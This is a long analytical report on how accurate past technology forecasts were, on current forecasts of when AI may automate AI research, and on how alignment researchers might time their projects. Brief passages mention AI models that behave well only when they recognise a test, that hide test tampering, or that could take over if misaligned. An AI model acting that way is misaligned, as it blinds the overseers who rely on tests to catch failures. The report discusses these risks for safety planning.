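In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the project checked 310 forecasts at first and 1,055 in a later extension. About 38% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

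Those two percentages come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which also reports a much better result from its own study. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if someone had built and qualified it (technology readiness level 8), was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally.

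The average score was 0.76. If every forecast that scored at least half counts as correct, 81% were correct. When Kott and Perconti also counted forecasts that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active, the figure rose to 89%. By that standard, the 1976 forecast of fusion power by 1998 would be a success.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they scored forecasts by different rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2000. Fye and colleagues also scored the timing, and found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Someone preparing a safeguard needs the stricter rule, because the looser one counts a forecast as correct even if the danger arrives twenty years early.

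The best-known list of long-range forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). The experts rated items such as cheap worldwide communication and business computers highest, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives lowest. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates.

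Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright's explanation is that computers were already improving along steady trends in 1967.

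Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents that the funder chose partly for their rigour, which may be why 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, rather than 14%. The longest forecasts succeeded no less often than the others, with a rate of 36% for those of more than twenty years and 34% for ten-year forecasts. But the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates mean that the errors, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast.

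Mullins also found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and most of the trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates between 20% and 68%.

Older forecasts were no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, and that experts did little better than non-experts. People predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves. This is discouraging for AI safety researchers, who need to know what a new system will do as well as when it will arrive.

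### Experts against trend lines

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For a given date in the past, they calculated the average yearly change in a technology's cost over the previous five years and assumed it would continue. They made 6,391 of these forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead, and compared each with what happened.

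In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and *m* is the number of years of past data, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average change, and it grows faster because the same mistake repeats every year. With five years of data, the bracket equals 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error roughly triples. Real errors are larger because bad years tend to follow bad years, so Farmer and Lafond adjust the formula.

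Research planners need the error in years rather than in dollars. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of 15%. With 33 years of data, the adjusted formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in price for a 17-year forecast, or about ten years of average progress. Transistor prices fell by almost 40% a year and were much steadier by comparison, so the same calculation gives an error of only about three years. This helps explain why chip planners were so good at predicting when chips would reach a given feature size. The solar example shows that planners can still be unsure of a date by ten years after a technology has improved for decades.

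Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. American experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs were also too low, by a factor of about three, for several decades.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts from experts and trend models for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The models came closer, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because new policies and markets had changed the whole sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers'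 warning that they studied one period and a group of related technologies, so a single surprise may account for many of the errors.

Some models forecast cost by extending its trend over time. The usual alternative, Wright's law, links cost to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two kinds of forecast usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so checking one against the other doesn't help much.

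Planners also have no standard correction to apply to every date. Energy costs fell faster than forecasters expected, while progress in Farmer and Lafond's sample was slightly slower than forecast at the longest range. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come early as late.

### Why the scores are hard to trust

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as "reliable". He adds that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that there is rarely a simple method to compare their forecasts with. Without that comparison, a list of easy predictions can get a high score without much skill.

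A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who does the scoring. Peter Diamandis, a business partner of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, credited Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86%. The blogger Dan Luu scored the list Diamandis had cited, taking each prediction as written, and got 7%.

Even careful researchers have to make choices that affect the result. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if the research succeeds" became a flat prediction. Their list also includes two pairs of contradictory forecasts, one about whether aircraft will carry electromagnetic guns and a similar one about lasers. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. Both pairs are in the lowest-scoring category, so part of the gap between physical and information technologies may reflect disagreement among the forecasters.

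People mostly remember the forecasts that came true. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can become famous for the 20. Researchers also can score only what somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count the military technologies that arrived without a forecast, and they consider this a more serious limitation than the forecasts' vague wording. It is also the more serious limitation for AI safety, because nobody prepares a safeguard against an unforeseen capability.

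### The six cases side by side

The table compares the cases, using the Webb telescope for spacecraft and the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak for the slip in vaccines.

| Case | Who set the need date | Could planners measure progress? | Slip | Fallback | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | chip makers | yes, in nanometres | 3 years early to 10 years late | older light source, at a higher cost | companies and governments |
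| Post-quantum cryptography | whoever can break the old codes | partly, since nobody can prove a code secure | unknown, but the US moved its main deadline 5 years earlier | second family for signatures, not yet for key agreement | governments and companies |
| Spacecraft | NASA | partly, by readiness level | 7½ years late after approval | launch later | mainly the US government |
| Nuclear energy | governments | yes, by energy released | on time to 12 years late, where funded | existing power stations | governments, recently also investors |
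| Vaccines | the outbreak | yes, once people fall ill | 100-day target missed by nearly 100 days so far | vaccine for a related virus, not yet proven | mainly governments and CEPI |
| AI companies' safety plans | developers and their rivals | capabilities partly, alignment hardly | 3 months early to 138 days late, with one plan dropped | hold the model back | the companies |

Chip makers, NASA and the governments that funded reactors could postpone their own dates, but cryptographers and vaccine researchers could not. In this respect, alignment research is more like cryptography and vaccine research than like the industries with the most detailed roadmaps.

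### Three generalisations

The chip roadmap was accurate about feature sizes but poor at predicting how manufacturers would make them. This supports the common claim that trends are easier to forecast than the technologies that will continue them, as do the bulk studies. But the long-standing trend in processor speed ended soon after the planners had extended it, so the claim is only useful to someone who can tell whether a trend will last. One practical check is to look for conflicts between projections, like the one between speed and heat in the 2001 chip roadmap.

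Delays seem to be long when a project needs performance that nobody has achieved, when many new parts have to work together, or when nobody pays for it. The need for a new physical principle fits the record less well. Extreme ultraviolet light and laser fusion both involved difficult physics and came at least ten years late, but researchers understood the principles long before the dates they missed and were struggling to make them work well enough. Other long delays had even less to do with new principles. Most of Webb's delay came after its new technologies were ready, and the lunar base in the 1963 space roadmap still doesn't exist, although people first landed on the Moon in 1969. All three conditions can apply to alignment research, even though it needs no new physics.

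A third claim is that roadmaps help more by putting work in the right order than by giving correct dates. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) similarly argues that forecasts can succeed without being accurate. Vaccines are the best example, because earlier work on coronaviruses proved useful even though nobody had predicted the year of the pandemic. The chip roadmap probably also helped suppliers, even when its dates were wrong.

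This is the best supported of the three generalisations, although no case has a comparison group that worked without a plan. Researchers can use a correct order to decide what to do first, but they still need at least a rough date to decide whether to begin this year or in five years, and how much money to take from other work. A sensible order also cannot make up for a lack of funding, as the 1976 fusion plan showed.

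### How alignment differs

Chip planners could measure line widths in nanometres, and vaccine researchers could count how many people fell ill. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how well aligned a model is. They can count how often it tampers with tests, but a low count might mean either that the model is honest or that it has become better at hiding what it does. Without a trusted measure, researchers can't tell how close they are to a solution, and they have no past trend to extend using methods like Farmer and Lafond's.

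Competition between developers makes the need date earlier and harder to predict. Chip makers competed too, but they published a shared roadmap, and a late machine mostly cost them money. In AI, the need date arrives when the first developer reaches the dangerous capability, whether or not the others are ready. For example, if each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of reaching it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. A careful company that plans only around its own progress could badly misjudge how much time it has.

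A failure of alignment may also go unnoticed until it causes harm. Engineers could see that their ultraviolet light source was too dim, and NASA's technicians found loose parts when they shook the telescope with sound. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass. Its developers might believe the research was finished on time and not realise there was a delay to correct.

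AI can speed up the research that prepares for it, because AI systems can run alignment experiments, whereas a half-built fusion reactor can't help design its own walls. Planners therefore can't set a start date by separately estimating when the research will be needed and how long it will take, then subtracting.

### Are these differences only of degree?

Each of these problems has appeared in some form before. Cryptographers can't prove their codes secure, their adversaries determine when new codes are needed, and a government that broke a code would probably keep it secret. AI systems now find weaknesses in new codes, which helps both their designers and would-be attackers. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. On this view, alignment is an unusually hard planning problem but doesn't need an entirely new kind of planning. Researchers can still rank their work by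 lead time, keep several approaches going and test methods before anyone depends on them.

This is a good argument for learning from the industrial cases, especially cryptography. But cryptographers had two advantages that alignment researchers lack. They knew exactly which quantum attack they were preparing for, and they can usually agree on whether someone has broken a code, because the attacker can show the recovered key.

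The size of the error can also decide whether a forecast date is useful. Solar panels and transistors both became cheaper for decades, and the same formula applies to both, but over 17 years it gives a typical error of three years for transistors and ten for solar panels. If a safeguard takes five years to develop, a three-year error may leave time to recover from a late start, but a ten-year error could mean the safeguard was needed before anyone began.

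## When dangerous AI capabilities may arrive

As of December 2026, forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts run from 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and also define that milestone differently, so a planner has to know what each date refers to.

### What each date refers to

The earliest date comes from Anthropic, an AI developer, which calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself. These two outcomes are very different, since AI can make a team much faster without being able to replace it. Anthropic also gives no probability and no latest date, so nothing that happens in 2027 can prove the statement wrong. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by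 early 2027?*, Redwood Research had argued that Anthropic's earlier prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 should have been more precise and was unlikely to come true.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that all of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

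In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

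*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the latest dates, from a panel surveyed in April and May. The panel considered AI on general sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

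People usually quote the 2050 figure without the 80%. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Patel's two dates suggest how much a single forecaster's estimate depends on the choice of milestone. The date for every field of expertise is about two years later than the date for AI research.

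The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so most of this 69-year gap probably comes from how people think about the two questions.

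The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel really do disagree, however, and their different definitions don't explain the gap. The panel's milestone is easier in one important respect, because it requires AI to beat a very good professional rather than top experts, as the project's does. Yet the panel gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039. The milestone's conditions on price and general agreement would add some delay, but hardly a decade. The panel also answered months before some of the evidence that persuaded the project was available.

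### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Technology forecasts in general have a mixed record. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly erred in one direction, as the table shows.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | apparently in September 2026 |
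| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
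| GDP and employment | no large effect yet | no large effect yet |

The Olympiad figures come from a review by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) of a tournament it held in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters but still badly wrong.

The forecast for software tasks quickly became outdated. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that nearly matched the panel's year-end forecast.

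Most of the other rows come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores forecasts over about 18 months, including Todd's own. The FrontierMath forecast is Todd's, from August 2025. The largest errors were in mathematics. Even *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in 2026.

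Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. First, AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Second, Todd misread low scores. Many tests follow a steady trend in which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be much closer to a high score than it looks.

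AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast, but most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. The overly optimistic forecasts came mainly from the leaders of AI companies, and Todd finds that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Planners should be careful about using economic statistics as a warning, because AI could transform research inside a few companies before it has much effect on GDP.

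Most of these errors come from underestimating the same trend, so they are not independent. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress between 2024 and 2026, but weaker evidence that they are underestimating it now.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than first occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75% in July. Individual measures varied widely around the average. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Revenue later overtook the scenario's. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest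 company in the scenario. In November, the speed-up of research appeared to overtake the scenario's too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the evidence for that speed-up. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

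METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

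The baseline period was already fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, an interpretation that released models alone could support.

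METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks, which are the parts forecasters need most. METR disclosed that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

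*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

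Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The two figures are surprisingly close. However, the calculation depends heavily on giving experiments and labour equal weight, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

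### Less time between warning and need

Faster AI progress could leave planners less time between a warning and the capability. Progress that used to take 18 months would take nine months at twice the speed, and between six and 14 months across METR's range of estimates.

The warning may also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI research by July 15. If so, the public learned of it almost four months later. At double speed, AI would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress in that time. METR did agree with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk.

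Anthropic was firmer about the speed-up in its public August report than in its private one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

Future warnings may be less clear. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, enough time for capabilities to advance as much as they once did in about five months.

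### A rough distribution for planners

The most useful milestone for alignment research is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Once a developer has it, AI may improve faster than people can check the work. The table combines three views of when the first developer will reach that point, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

| By the end of | Fast view | Middle view | Slow view | Average |
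|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 2028 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 90% | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| 2035 | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% |
| 2040 | 97% | 95% | 36% | 76% |

The fast view follows the AI Futures Project, with "likely" in 2027 taken as 60%. The middle view follows Patel, with "a couple of years" taken as even odds by the end of 2028. The slow view averages Erdil's figures with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which come to about 22% by 2040 and are assumed to be close to zero for 2028. The other entries are rough guesses to fill in the curves.

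The average of the views gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by mid-2029 and a 24% chance that it arrives after 2040 or never. Doubling the weight of the slow view moves the median to mid-2031, and doubling the weight of the fast view moves it to autumn 2028.

There are arguments for giving more weight to either view. The faster forecasters have been more accurate recently, and the slow view's dates are probably a little too late for dangerous capabilities, since Erdil and the panel were forecasting broader milestones. But the fast view relies heavily on one assessment whose best evidence is secret.

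### How quickly such estimates move

Estimates like these can go out of date within months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that the length of the software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Another was that a new model impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the task length such AI would have to manage from three years to one.

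In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, about 28 months away. By November the project expected one in 2027, at most 14 months away, so the time remaining had halved in three months. Even under the project's most aggressive model, the acceleration implied by METR's figures had been less than 4% likely.

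Larger groups also change their minds. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have been steadier on a different question, how important AI will be by 2040. Their average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale over nine months.

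Most of the recent changes have been to earlier dates, but a planner shouldn't assume that the next one will be too. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year already have reason to do so now. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions. It published a scenario set in 2027, later put its median for automated coding in late 2029, and has now returned to 2027.

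## Choosing a start date when the need date is uncertain

If a dangerous AI capability might arrive in 2028 or in 2045, a planner has no single need date to count back from. Mosca's inequality doesn't cover this case, because its *z* is one number. But a planner with a rough distribution of arrival dates can still estimate how much a later start would reduce the chance of being ready, and compare projects on that basis.

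### What a delay costs

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the capability has arrived by time *t*, in years from now. A project that takes *L* years and starts now is ready in time if the capability arrives after year *L*, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(*L*). If it starts *d* years later, the probability falls to 1 − *F*(*L* + *d*). The delay therefore costs

*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)

The probability that a delay makes the project late is the probability that the capability arrives between the project's original finishing date and its new one. If the capability arrives before the original date, the project would have been late anyway, and if it arrives after the new date, the project is still in time.

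Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 1, 3, 6 or 14 years. The table shows how a two-year delay affects projects of different lengths.

| Length of project | Chance of being ready if started now | Chance if started in two years | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 3½ years | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 11 years | 25% | 25% | none |
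| 13 years | 25% | 0% | 25 points |

The five-year project loses half its chance of being ready in time, while the eleven-year project loses none. The eleven-year project can be ready only if the capability takes 14 years to arrive, which leaves three years to spare. So the longest project is not always the most urgent, although it would be if every project had the same known need date.

Uncertainty about the need date affects the order of work. If a team with a two-year project and an eleven-year project did the short one first, it would finish them in years 2 and 13. The short project would have a 75% chance of being ready in time, and the long one 25%. If the team did the long one first, it would finish them in years 11 and 13, and each would have a 25% chance.

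With only four possible dates, a short delay reduces the chance of finishing in time by either zero or 25 percentage points. With a smoother distribution, the reduction from a short delay is roughly its length multiplied by the yearly probability of arrival around the time the project would finish. On the averaged AI forecast, a one-year delay from the end of 2026 reduces the chance by 17 percentage points for a one-year project and only about one point for a nine-year project.

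If the capability has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, a two-year delay reduces any project's chance of finishing first by 19% of its original value. A two-year project's chance falls from 81% to 66%, and a ten-year project's from 35% to 28%. The shorter project loses more percentage points because its chance was higher to begin with.

Urgency is different from importance. Even if the eleven-year project's result were worth ten times as much as the five-year project's, the eleven-year project could still wait two years.

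In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much the possible arrival of "transformative" AI reduces the value of writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and Ord gives such AI, which could take over the world if misaligned, about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On the averaged forecast, which uses a somewhat different milestone, it would keep only about 38%.

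### If a late result still has some value

The formula gives a late result no value, which is often too strict. If a new code arrives two years after a machine that can break the old one, it still protects every message sent with it from then on.

Suppose instead that a result loses a tenth of its value for each year it is late. With the same four arrival dates, the two-year delay now loses 12.5% of the five-year project's full value and 10% of the eleven-year project's. The two are almost equally urgent, although the forecast of arrival hasn't changed. A planner therefore needs to know whether a late result would be worthless or only less valuable.

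Unfinished research may be useful too. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take over research agendas that people had begun, and that without such agendas people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If the capability arrives in six years, an eleven-year project that starts now would have six years of progress to hand over, compared with four if it starts in two years. This is a reasonable argument for starting some long projects that have little chance of finishing. But it assumes that people can trust the AI to continue the work, which may be what the research was meant to establish.

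### If the length of the research depends on AI progress

The formula also assumes that the project's length is known and doesn't depend on when the capability arrives. An uncertain length is easy to handle by averaging. If a project is equally likely to take five or eleven years, whatever the arrival date, a two-year delay loses the average of 25 points and zero, or 12.5 points.

The effect of a delay can depend heavily on how the project's length is related to the arrival date. Suppose the project takes five years if the capability arrives in year 1 or 3, and eleven years if it arrives in year 6 or 14. The delay then doesn't change the chance of finishing in time, because the project is already late for the first three dates and has three years to spare for the fourth. If the lengths are swapped, the delay lowers that chance by 25 percentage points. In general, a delay lowers the chance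 of finishing in time by the probability that the project's float (the arrival date minus the project's length) is above zero but no longer than the delay.

It isn't obvious how the need date and the time the research takes depend on each other in alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two scenarios. In one, AI starts solving key safety problems in 2030, while progress in capabilities still depends on building more computing power, and doesn't speed up capabilities research until 2032. In the other, capabilities leap ahead, but alignment research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it depends on new concepts and its feedback is less clear. Anyone who counts on AI to shorten the research has to explain why the second scenario is unlikely.

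### When AI can speed up part of the work

Suppose a project has two years of calendar-bound work and three years of other work, and that from year 1 AI speeds up the other work fivefold. The finishing date then depends on the order in which the work is done as well as the start date.

| Plan | Calculation | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, calendar-bound part first | 2 + 3/5 | 2.6 years |
| Start now, calendar-bound part last | 1 + 2/5 + 2 | 3.4 years |
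| Start in year 1, calendar-bound part first | 1 + 2 + 3/5 | 3.6 years |

In the first plan, researchers gain a full year because they spend the first year on work that AI can't speed up. In the second, they spend that year on work that AI could later do in 0.2 years, so they finish only 0.2 years earlier than if they had waited. If the capability arrives in year 1, 3, 6 or 14, the research has a 75% chance of being ready under the first plan and a 50% chance under the other two.

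Researchers can't always choose the order of their work. A vaccine maker, for example, can't begin a trial before it has a vaccine. In a project like that, waiting a year for AI help delays the result by about ten weeks and saves most of a year's work. But if the help never arrives, the team that waits saves nothing and finishes in year 6 instead of year 5.

Some people go further and say that most of the useful safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do it, so most present work is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* sees some logic in this but suggests that people who say it may simply lack ideas. The argument is strongest if AI will just add much more of the same kind of work, and weaker if early work multiplies what AI can do later, for example by giving it a better question or a reliable way to check its answers.

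### Serial and parallel research

Research is *parallel* if many people can do it at once, and *serial* if each step has to wait for the one before. In *A note about differential technological development*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares illustrates the difference with a project of 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so a large enough field could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join.

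If the capability is 26 years away, this project has one year of float. Work that brings the capability two years closer makes the project late, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel part. Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who defend work that advances AI capabilities by saying it advances alignment more.

The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how much of the research is serial. One commenter objects that the note's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can do much more in parallel, as faster technological progress during wars suggests. Another replies that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has specified it, and that alignment researchers haven't reached that stage. The first commenter adds that prioritizing serial work makes less sense if planners can't tell in advance which work is serial.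 That seems right, since researchers often discover which tasks depend on others only by doing them.

Adding people can also help without speeding anyone up, because they can try more approaches. If ten independent approaches each have a 5% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Large numbers of AI researchers would face limits too. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and then combine their results. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with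 the same knowledge, but he still expects a limit at any given time.

Hardly anyone has measured this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The limit matters for start dates because it determines how much AI can shorten a project. A low limit would make safety research take longer, but it would also slow AI's ability to improve AI, which would push back the need date.

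### The case for waiting

Ord gave the main argument for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may learn that a different part mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may have tools that make the same work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

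Research can also go out of date. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that between 1% and 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in general, didn't arrive until 2050.

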